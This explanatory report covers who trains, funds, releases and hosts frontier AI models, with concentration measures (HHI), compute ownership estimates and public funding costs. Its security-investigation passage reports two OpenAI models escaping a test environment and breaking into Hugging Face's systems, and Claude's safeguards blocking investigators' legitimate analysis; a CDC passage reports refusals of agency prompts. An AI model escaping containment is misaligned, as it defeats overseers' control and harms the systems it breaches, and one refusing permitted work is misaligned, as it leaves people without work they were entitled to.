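# Who builds frontier AI models, and how the models are funded, released and hosted

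## What frontier models, weights and compute are, and what has to be decided

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at a given time. These models write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models. The few organisations that train them are called frontier laboratories. The data centres used to train and run the models also belong to a small number of companies. Governments fund this industry, buy from it and regulate it. In each role they have to decide which projects to fund, who may obtain a finished model, whose machines it runs on, and who controls those machines.

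### From chips to users

Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. It comes from specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which companies install in data centres by the thousand. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates this by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

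Training turns compute and data into weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process in stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they feed it to a neural network, a mathematical structure of connected nodes. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of some connections, and those strengths are the weights. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. The data, labour and compute for a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

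Training a model produces a file of weights, also called parameters. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive. Weights are extremely expensive to make but almost free to copy, and this difference causes much of the difficulty over release, licensing and theft.

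To use the model, someone has to load the weights file onto suitable chips and run it, a step called inference. Most users reach the model through a host that does this for them. With API access, a program can send requests to the host and receive answers without receiving the weights. Newer "reasoning" models generate long intermediate steps before they answer, so they need more compute for each request. The host usually adds other software around the model, including filters that detect and block harmful requests. These filters are not part of the weights, so a person who downloads only the weights does not get them.

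The hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle) own most of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions presumably rely mostly on their parent companies' chips. Google both supplies Anthropic and competes with it, and decides how to divide its chips among renters, its own laboratory and products such as search.

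### One model, five parties

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was a customer for Claude, and its use of the model shows how many parties can be involved in supplying one. A chip maker such as Nvidia sells processors to cloud companies. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's warfighting cloud, and Defense One (2026) reported that Claude was at first the only frontier model on classified networks partly because it was the easiest to deploy there. Anthropic trained the model. Scientific American reported that Palantir, a defence technology company, partnered with Anthropic to host it inside secure military networks.

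In late 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused two of them, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. One of its stated reasons was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic sued, and the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes in unusual detail who controls a deployed model.

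| Party | Can it switch the model off? | Can it change the model? | Can it inspect the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker (such as Nvidia) | Not ordinarily, once it has delivered the chips | No | No |
| Cloud company (AWS) | Yes, by withdrawing the machines | No | It tests each new version before approval |
| Laboratory (Anthropic) | No | Only by training a replacement | It knows how it trained the model, but cannot see the Department's prompts |
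| Host (Palantir) | Yes, by ceasing to serve it | It can install a different model | It can observe the model's behaviour, within the customer's security rules |
| Customer (the Department) | Yes | It decides which version to approve | It tests behaviour and holds the prompts; the inner workings stay opaque |

The entries for the laboratory and the customer are based on the court's findings, and those for the other three are inferred largely from who operates the machines.

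The court found it undisputed that Anthropic's role ended with providing the model. A deployed version does not change, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. A new version replaces the old one completely, after cloud providers and the Department have tested it. Anthropic's usage policy was only a contractual limit, because the company could not see how the Department used Claude or enforce the policy by technical means. Government customers had much more direct control. The federal personnel office blocked access to Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed it within about a week. The Department allowed 180 days for removing Claude from military systems, which was a bigger job.

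A laboratory has far more control over customers of its own service. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, the model refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. Anthropic said in its public statement of February 2026 that it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. It had no comparable way to cut off access to the version inside the Pentagon's networks.

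The courts disagreed about how much the laboratory's remaining power matters. The California court ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had acted unlawfully. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, applying a different statute, ruled two to one for the Department. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". A laboratory does control a model's design, so the ruling is compatible with the finding that Anthropic could not reach a deployed copy. It is still unclear whether a customer's tests would catch a deliberate change in the next version. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*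 listed it as ongoing in November.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Claude is a closed model, which means its developer keeps the weights and others can use the model only through a service. Users can build products on a closed model and sometimes pay for fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour. They cannot study the weights, move the model to a host of their choice, or keep it running after the developer withdraws it. The developer can correct faults for everyone at once and watch for misuse on its own service.

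Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A user can run the model on private machines without sending data to a third party, fine-tune it for a minority language or a law office, and examine its internals. The user may be unable to rebuild it from scratch, because the developer may have kept the training data and code private. The developer can no longer correct or recall the model once it is released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button", and users can remove the safeguards through fine-tuning at little cost.

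Willison found seven providers offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, on the day Moonshot released the weights. Most charged the same as Moonshot, so buyers could choose a host but had little choice of price that day. Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi K3* gives K3's list price as $3 per million tokens of input (tokens are the word fragments that models process), compared with $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $10 for Anthropic's Claude Fable. A model that needs more tokens to finish a task can cost more than its list price suggests.

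Open weights do not make a model cheap to run on one's own hardware. Just holding K3's weights takes about twenty H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model is widely deployable only if many parties may lawfully obtain it and can also afford to run it on hardware they choose.

Open-source AI is an even stricter standard, though companies and journalists often use the term for any model with public weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. People can make little use of these freedoms without the materials used to build the model, so its *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* calls for the data preparation software, the training software, the weights and all the training data that the developer can legally share. With these, a user can search the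 training data for the source of a fault or, given enough compute, try to repeat the training. Meta's Llama models don't meet this definition because Meta restricts their use and withholds the training code. Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" and does not claim that it is open source.

### Five decisions, and who takes them now

A public decision-maker meets the choices in roughly this order.

1. What to fund. Companies take most of this decision today through their capital budgets. Governments contribute as customers, as with the Pentagon's contracts of up to $200 million for each of four US laboratories, and as sponsors of national projects. Nvidia groups government-backed projects outside the United States under the label "sovereign AI". They made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI judged that companies own most of them.
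2. How widely to release a model. The developer usually decides alone, and there are several degrees between closed and open. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard in 2025, so one company could publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous to release.
3. On what terms to distribute the weights. The developer writes the licence. Moonshot, for example, requires a separate agreement from any business that sells access to models if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub add their own rules and can remove a model.
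4. Where to host it. Laboratories and their cloud partners choose for closed models, although a large customer can insist on its own secure environment. With open weights, each cloud customer can choose a provider or run the model itself.
5. Who controls compute. Chip makers choose their buyers, and hyperscalers divide the chips between outside customers and their own laboratories and products. Governments intervene mainly through export controls.

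Each choice narrows the later ones. Once weights are public, no government or company can confine the model to approved hosts, and licence terms may do little to limit its use. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged military use of Meta's models in China, which Meta's licence prohibited. Control of compute, the last choice, still has some effect after the weights are public, because a downloaded model needs chips to run.

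### Four aims and a test budget

Four aims apply to all five decisions. Price and choice means users can get capable AI at a reasonable price from more than one supplier. Security against misuse and theft means people cannot easily use a model to cause serious harm or steal weights its developer has kept private. Outside scrutiny means people independent of the developer can examine a model and report what they find. The spread of power means no single company, government or small group of them can decide alone who uses advanced AI and for what.

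Security measures hindered an investigation in July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigators first turned to Claude, but its safeguards blocked much of the work because they did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. The investigators then used a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which helped them work out how the intrusion had happened. An attacker could have downloaded the same model. Brookings uses the episode as part of its case for open weights, but it is also consistent with a more modest remedy, in which laboratories relax safeguards for investigators whose identity they have verified.

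Each funding option receives the same hypothetical $1 billion of public money, so that the options can be compared on equal terms. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, at up to $828 billion. The $1 billion is about 0.12% of that, or less than eleven hours of the five companies' spending. It is much larger relative to the cost of developing one leading model, which is hundreds of millions of dollars, though serving that model to users adds further costs every day. A funder with $1 billion could therefore change what a single laboratory or a community of researchers can do, but could not match the owners of the large data centres by building more data centres.

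## How to measure concentration, and why it arises

A market is concentrated when a few suppliers account for most of it. Buyers then have little choice or bargaining power, and the suppliers can set terms for everyone who depends on them. How concentrated the AI industry looks depends heavily on what one counts. Published figures for AI range from about 490 to 10,000, the maximum, on the index that competition authorities use.

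### Computing the index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the suppliers in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large suppliers more weight. A company with 30% of the market adds 900 points, while thirty companies with 1% each add 30 in total.

In the third quarter of 2025, for example, Amazon took 29% of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025).

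29² + 20² + 13² = 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410

This sum leaves out the remaining 38% of the market, which many smaller companies share. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each layer of the AI supply chain and reports the same figure for cloud. Where a source gives only a combined total for small suppliers, Akimitsu does not square it, which treats each supplier as tiny and makes the index a lower bound. The error is small here because the fourth-largest provider, Alibaba, had about 4%, which means the smaller companies could add at most about 150 points.

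An index is easier to picture as a number of equal companies, which is 10,000 divided by the index. If n companies have equal shares, each has 100/n percent, and the squares of those shares add up to 10,000/n. For cloud, 10,000/1,410 is about 7, so the market is about as concentrated as one split equally among seven companies. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, which corresponds to between five and six equal companies. Under their 2010 guidelines, the threshold was 2,500, which corresponds to four equal companies.

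A merger between companies with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by that amount. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy's figures for the third quarter of 2026: Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Oracle and Alibaba 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce 2% each. These nine shares give an index of 1,346. If Microsoft and Google merged their cloud businesses, the index would rise by 2 × 19 × 16 = 608 points to 1,954, which is above the American threshold.

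### From models down to minerals

Akimitsu applied this method to the whole supply chain, from the models people use to the minerals that go into chips. The last column below is 10,000 divided by the index.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one developer) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
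| Chip design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and advanced packaging joins the two. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, does most of this packaging. Only the Dutch company ASML makes leading-edge lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Chip makers also need small amounts of the metal gallium.

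Layers of the supply chain further from the user are generally more concentrated. Akimitsu argues that the public debate about competition therefore focuses mostly on the least concentrated layer, model developers. Competition law is also weakest in the most concentrated layers. A competition authority can block a merger between two cloud companies, but it cannot create a second maker of lithography machines or order a foreign government to license exports.

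The danger of a monopoly in a mineral used in chips is that supply could stop altogether. China began to require licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. A higher price would hardly matter, because it raises the cost of a chip only in proportion to the mineral's share of that cost. If gallium were 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would make the chip 0.1% more expensive.

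The table shows concentration rising steeply from models to chip-making, partly because of how Akimitsu measured it. Akimitsu counts minerals by country but models by developer, and counting by country nearly always gives a higher index. The packaging figure covers only CoWoS, TSMC's own process, so that market will belong almost entirely to TSMC. Including other companies' packaging methods would lower the index. Memory and lithography have neither problem, so the rise itself is probably real. As Akimitsu acknowledges, a high index is also weak evidence of power over prices where new suppliers can enter easily or the buyer is powerful.

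### Why the same models score 490 and 5,539

Akimitsu gives two more indices for the model layer, both based on Epoch AI's database of frontier models. The index by developer was about 490 in 2025, equivalent to about 20 developers with equal shares. The index by developers' nationality was about 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares.

Both indices count model releases, and they differ almost entirely because one groups the releases by developer and the other by country. Suppose twenty developers each release 5% of the models. The index by developer is 20 × 5² = 500. If ten of those developers are American and ten are Chinese, each country has 50%, and the index by country is 2 × 50² = 5,000.

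The years differ too, which exaggerates the gap. The 2026 index covers only the 23 models that developers had released by July, so a few models can change it a lot. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would produce exactly 5,539, but moving two models from the first country to the second would lower the index to about 4,930. The right figure to compare with 490 is the index for 2025, the last complete year, which is about 4,040. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 frontier models (48%), and American organisations released 68 (41%).

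The developer index helps a buyer who wants to know whether other companies could supply a model. The country index is more useful to a government that worries about two other governments restricting supply. Neither index is weighted by how many people use each model, so an obscure release counts as much as a very popular one.

### Where to draw the boundary

Akimitsu's figure of 1,150 takes account of use, but only on the OpenRouter marketplace, so it leaves out people who open ChatGPT directly. Chinese developers accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026, but their share of AI use in general may well be different.

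Measuring concentration by spending gives a different result. *Concentrating Intelligence*, by the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024), reports shares of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023: OpenAI had 39%, Microsoft 30% and Google DeepMind 7%. The squares of these shares add up to 2,470, equivalent to about four equal suppliers. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. For a buyer worried about depending on one model, it makes sense to combine the two companies' shares, which raises the index to 69² + 7² = 4,810, or about two equal suppliers. The lower figure is more appropriate for a buyer who only wants a second company to negotiate with.

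The market for chips is also hard to define. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs. Akimitsu puts the leading supplier's share at 86% for all AI accelerators, a wider category that includes chips such as Google's TPUs. A market should include the products a buyer could easily switch to and leave out those it could not really use. A laboratory that can rewrite its software for TPUs is therefore in the wider market, while a university whose software runs only on Nvidia's chips is in the narrower one.

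### Who owns the chips

Cloud revenue is a poor guide to AI compute, since it includes ordinary storage and computing and leaves out chips that companies keep for their own use. Epoch AI therefore estimates chip ownership directly, in H100-equivalents. By this measure, the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google alone at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, and all Chinese companies together at just over 5%.

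A top-five share of 71% sounds more alarming than the corresponding HHI. Google's quarter contributes 625 points. The other four hold about 46% between them, which adds at least 529 points if their shares are equal and up to about 1,070 if two of them hold nearly all of it. The HHI for ownership would therefore be roughly 1,150 to 1,700, plus a little for smaller owners, which is probably below the American threshold. The trend is more worrying, because the five companies' combined share rose by eight percentage points in less than two years.

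No public register of chips exists, so Epoch AI starts its estimate with the total number sold, which it infers from manufacturers' revenue and average prices. Nvidia has repeatedly disclosed that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the companies using financial analysts' estimates, then compares the result with each company's capital spending. Meta's spending grew so fast in 2025 that Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's sales from about 11% to 13%. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies. Finally, it repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs to see how much the result varies.

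The estimates still have several weaknesses. Most are analysts' figures from 2024 that Epoch AI extended to 2025. H100-equivalents are based on a chip's maximum speed on paper, which may differ from its speed on real work. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. By one estimate, smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, which is a lot for the laboratories that received them but under 1% of the world total.

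### Who uses them

Ownership figures are a poor measure of compute use by laboratories that rent their compute, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI published a first estimate of use in May 2026, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. The five best-equipped laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10% to 15%. The rest went to advertising and recommendation systems, smaller developers, open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

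Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives an estimate for each laboratory, with a range that Epoch AI considers 90% likely to contain the true figure.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
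| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates for the five laboratories add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Whether that is less than half of the world total depends on how quickly companies install the chips they buy. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five laboratories used 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the share was 51%.

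The OpenAI estimate is the most reliable, because the company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how this capacity was converted into a number of chips. Epoch AI adjusted the 1.9 gigawatts for rounding and for doubt about which equipment OpenAI included. It divided the power among types of Nvidia chip in proportion to Nvidia's sales at the time, then used each chip's power consumption to calculate how many there were. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the number from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and the going rental price of chips. The result was 1.64 million, close to the main estimate.

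The figure for Anthropic is less certain. It is based mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference, but so could an error in the memo. For DeepMind and Meta, it is hard to know how the parent company divides its chips between the laboratory and other work, which is why DeepMind's range is so wide. It is not clear whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more compute.

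The HHI also depends heavily on the total used to calculate shares. With these figures, shares of the five laboratories' combined compute give an HHI of about 2,220, which is highly concentrated. Shares of the 16 million chips running worldwide give about 325, plus whatever the other users would add. The higher figure is relevant to the contest among the five to build the most capable model, while the lower one matters to a hospital or small company that needs compute for something else.

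| Question | Suitable measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Can a buyer change to another model? | Use or spending, by developer | Two brands may run on the same model |
| Can a buyer change to another host? | Cloud revenue, by company | It includes ordinary computing and ignores the cost of moving |
| Who could refuse to supply compute? | Chip ownership | An owner may have leased its chips out for years |
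| Who could train a larger model next? | Compute use, by laboratory | Many of the chips are busy serving customers |
| Could one government restrict supply? | Shares by country | It hides competition between companies in the same country |
| Could one failure halt production? | HHI for each step of chip-making | It ignores stockpiles and possible substitutes |

### Why costs favour large developers

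Korinek and Vipra explain the tendency towards concentration by the structure of a developer's costs. Pre-training a model is a large fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many people use the result. Adapting the model to a particular use, such as medicine or programming, adds a smaller fixed cost. Answering each request adds a variable cost, which is low by comparison. If pre-training costs F, each of n adaptations costs f, and the developer answers Q requests at a cost of c each, then

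average cost per request = c + (F + n·f) / Q

As Q grows, the fixed costs spread over more requests and the average cost falls towards c, which is an economy of scale. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and OpenAI's price in late 2024 of about $10 per million tokens, which was probably close to its cost. If a developer with those costs served 10 trillion tokens, it would need another $13 per million to recover its training costs, for a total of $23. A rival that served 100 trillion would need only another $1.30, for a total of $11.30, so it could charge half as much and still break even.

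General models also create an economy of scope. A developer that already has one can enter a new line of business for f, while a newcomer pays F + f. One model can edit text, check software and plan a holiday, so these savings apply in far more markets than they would for a specialised product.

Korinek and Vipra then examine the inputs, of which compute is the most expensive. Spending on compute for frontier systems had grown about threefold a year over fifteen years. Data favours companies that already run search engines, email services or social networks, especially because 79% of news sites in the United States had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, the economist Gans treats training data and input data, which users feed into a model, as separate markets. Training data mostly affects who can enter the industry, while input data has more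 effect on the quality and price of a company's service once it has entered. Synthetic data, which models generate, can replace some of the data a newcomer lacks, but producing it takes compute.

Skilled researchers are scarce and prefer to work where they have enough compute for ambitious experiments, so companies with more chips also attract more talent. Large companies can also hire a competitor's staff without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the employees of Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept, and Google with Character.ai.

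These advantages reinforce one another. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a loop in which compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company spent roughly twice as much on compute in the second quarter as in the first. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as the year before, a rate that would use up the test budget of $1 billion in about a week.

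Korinek and Vipra's two main concerns follow from this structure. The first is that the market could tip, meaning one developer's lead becomes self-sustaining and the others drop out. The second is that a company that controls an input, such as cloud computing, could also own or finance a model developer and favour it over its competitors.

By their own account, the market in late 2024 was far from tipping. The best models of the four leading laboratories were so similar that users comparing two answers preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only 57.7% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text with GPT-4 by 92% in less than twenty months, and prices across the industry barely covered variable costs. Such low prices are good for buyers but hard to sustain. If the price falls to c, nobody recovers F, and only developers with rich parent companies or patient investors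 can stay in business, so fierce competition could eventually lead to concentration.

### How much of a lead compute can buy

If compute decides which model is best, the owners of compute have a lasting advantage. If clever methods matter more, a small laboratory can catch up. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected data on 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025, including each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Then they fitted this equation:

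log-odds of score = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score y is ln(y / (1 − y)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further gains are harder to see. The period effect captures methods the whole field learned. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", is a company's consistent ability to get more from the same compute. The remainder is specific to one model.

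The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. All else equal, a model that scores 84.6% would score about 71% with a tenth of the compute. Dividing any other effect by β gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. The effect for the latest period was 0.69, so shared progress over roughly two years was equivalent to using 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute. Developer effects, measured relative to small developers, ranged from the equivalent of 2.3 times as much compute for DeepSeek to about 61 times for the most efficient developers.

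Scale mattered most at the frontier. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, scored 30.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last, scored 84.6% and used about 5,000 times as much training compute. The gain in log-odds was 2.5. More compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer effect 0.3, while GPT-4.5's relative inefficiency subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of frontier models to compute.

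The result was nearly the opposite below the frontier. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold during the period, or almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Company methods and shared progress contributed about equally to the 50-fold drop. Many developers may therefore be able to afford a capability a few years after only the richest laboratories could.

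The frontier result of 80% to 90% is less certain than it looks. Many of the 809 models are variants of the same base models, so they are not 809 independent data points. The training compute figures for the big closed models are a website's estimates, although leaving those models out did not change the overall pattern. The developer effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies of most interest here, are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The result also depends on β, which was only 0.47 among the larger models of major developers. With that value, the 5,000-fold growth in compute would explain a little over two-thirds of the gain from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5.

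The study also leaves out reasoning models, because its data do not cover the compute they use while answering. When the ten reasoning models in the data were included, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor. Nearly all of today's leading models are reasoning models, so the exact percentages may not apply to them.

### Is concentration inevitable?

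A rising fixed cost does not by itself reduce the number of frontier developers. A market can support roughly as many developers as its total profit above variable cost can pay for, so revenue matters as much as fixed cost. The argument that concentration is inevitable is based on cost alone. Frontier performance depends on compute, and spending on compute multiplies every year, so fewer companies can afford to compete. But revenue has grown too. The whole generative AI market was worth about $3 billion in 2023, and by early 2026 Anthropic alone was earning revenue at ten times that rate.

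Entry has also been more successful than the theory would predict. In September 2023 Korinek and Vipra described a market in which GPT-4 was clearly ahead. By November 2024 sixteen laboratories had models that ranked above the original GPT-4. One was xAI, which reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter, though few can. An entrant that builds a data centre may also have less use for it than a competitor does. By 2026 xAI was renting its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic.

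Chinese developers' output is hard to explain by compute alone. Chinese companies owned about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, yet Chinese organisations released nearly half of that year's frontier models in Epoch AI's data. Compute rented abroad and smuggled chips may explain part of this. The counting method may also contribute, since a model near the frontier counts as much as one that advances it. Efficiency, where Mertens and colleagues found the largest gains, probably explains the rest. The 66% Chinese share on OpenRouter suggests that many users who can choose freely do not need the best model.

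Smaller developers can reproduce last year's capabilities at a fraction of the original cost, which limits what the leaders can charge for them. Staying at the frontier is harder, because the compute it requires has grown much faster than methods have improved. New companies are still entering the cloud business too, but Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation.

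Concentration could rise faster. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two leading laboratories start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, so the laboratories might run short of chips to rent before then. An index based on the number of models released could stay near 500 even as two companies came to use most of the world's AI compute, because small developers would go on publishing models.

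## Funding the data centres of large cloud companies

A government that wants more compute can support the companies that already own most of it. This can add capacity quickly, and the government doesn't have to learn how to build and run a data centre. But these companies already spend so much of their own money that public support may change very little.

### How public support reaches the companies

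Tax exemptions are the best-documented form of support. Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, charges no sales tax on the servers, software and other equipment that qualifying data centres buy. Cardinal News (2026) puts the lost revenue at $1.9 billion a year. To qualify, a company generally has to create at least 50 jobs and invest $150 million, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025). The state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, found that some localities had also greatly reduced their own taxes on computer equipment.

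Governments can also offer land and faster permits, guarantee loans, buy shares, or promise to buy computing time from data centres that have not been built yet. These forms of support differ mainly in who loses money if demand for AI falls.

| Form of support | What the public gives | Who carries the loss if demand falls |
|---|---|---|
| Tax exemption | Tax it would have collected on equipment | The company, but the public cannot recover the tax it has waived |
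| Land and faster permits | A cheap site or an earlier start | The company, though the public may be left with an idle site and unused power lines |
| Loan guarantee | A promise to repay lenders if the borrower cannot | The public, once the company's shareholders have lost their stake |
| Equity | Money in exchange for shares | The public and the other shareholders, in proportion to their shares |
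| Advance purchase | A promise to buy computing time at an agreed price | The public for the time it promised to buy, the company for the rest |

Suppose a data centre costs $4 billion, with $1 billion from shareholders and $3 billion from lenders, and a fall in demand cuts its value to $2 billion. Without public support, the shareholders and the lenders lose $1 billion each. If the government had guaranteed the first $1 billion of the lenders' losses, taxpayers would cover the lenders' entire loss. If the government had supplied the equity, it would also lose $1 billion, but it would have shared the profits if demand had risen. If it had agreed to buy $1 billion of computing time and the market price then halved, it would receive the computing time but pay $500 million more than the market price.

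### What $1 billion buys

The European Union's plan for "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for AI, gives a recent published cost. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, is organising the programme. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) puts the investment at €4–5 billion or more per site, and the minimum size at 75,000 H100-equivalents for a medium site and 100,000 for a large one. If the lower cost applies to the medium site and the higher cost to the large one, an H100-equivalent costs €50,000 to €53,000. That is $56,000 to $60,000 at about $1.12 to the euro, the rate that Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) listed on 3 November. The test budget of $1 billion would buy about 17,000 to 18,000 H100-equivalents.

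Power consumption gives a rough check. The tender requires 120 megawatts for a medium site and 150 for a large one, so both cost about $37 million per megawatt, and $1 billion pays for about 27 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had roughly 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2025. At that density, 27 megawatts would power about 24,000 H100-equivalents. The tender's figure is lower because it is based on minimum sizes and because newer chips do more work for the same power.

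A reasonable range is therefore 17,000 to 24,000 H100-equivalents. The top of the range matches JUPITER, the most powerful of the EU's existing AI supercomputers, but is less than 0.5% of what Google owned at the end of 2025. The five companies whose 2026 capital spending plans total up to $828 billion could buy about 14 million H100-equivalents at the tender's cost per unit, if they spent everything on AI data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers' capital spending is growing by around 70% a year, so their combined budget grows by roughly the test budget every day.

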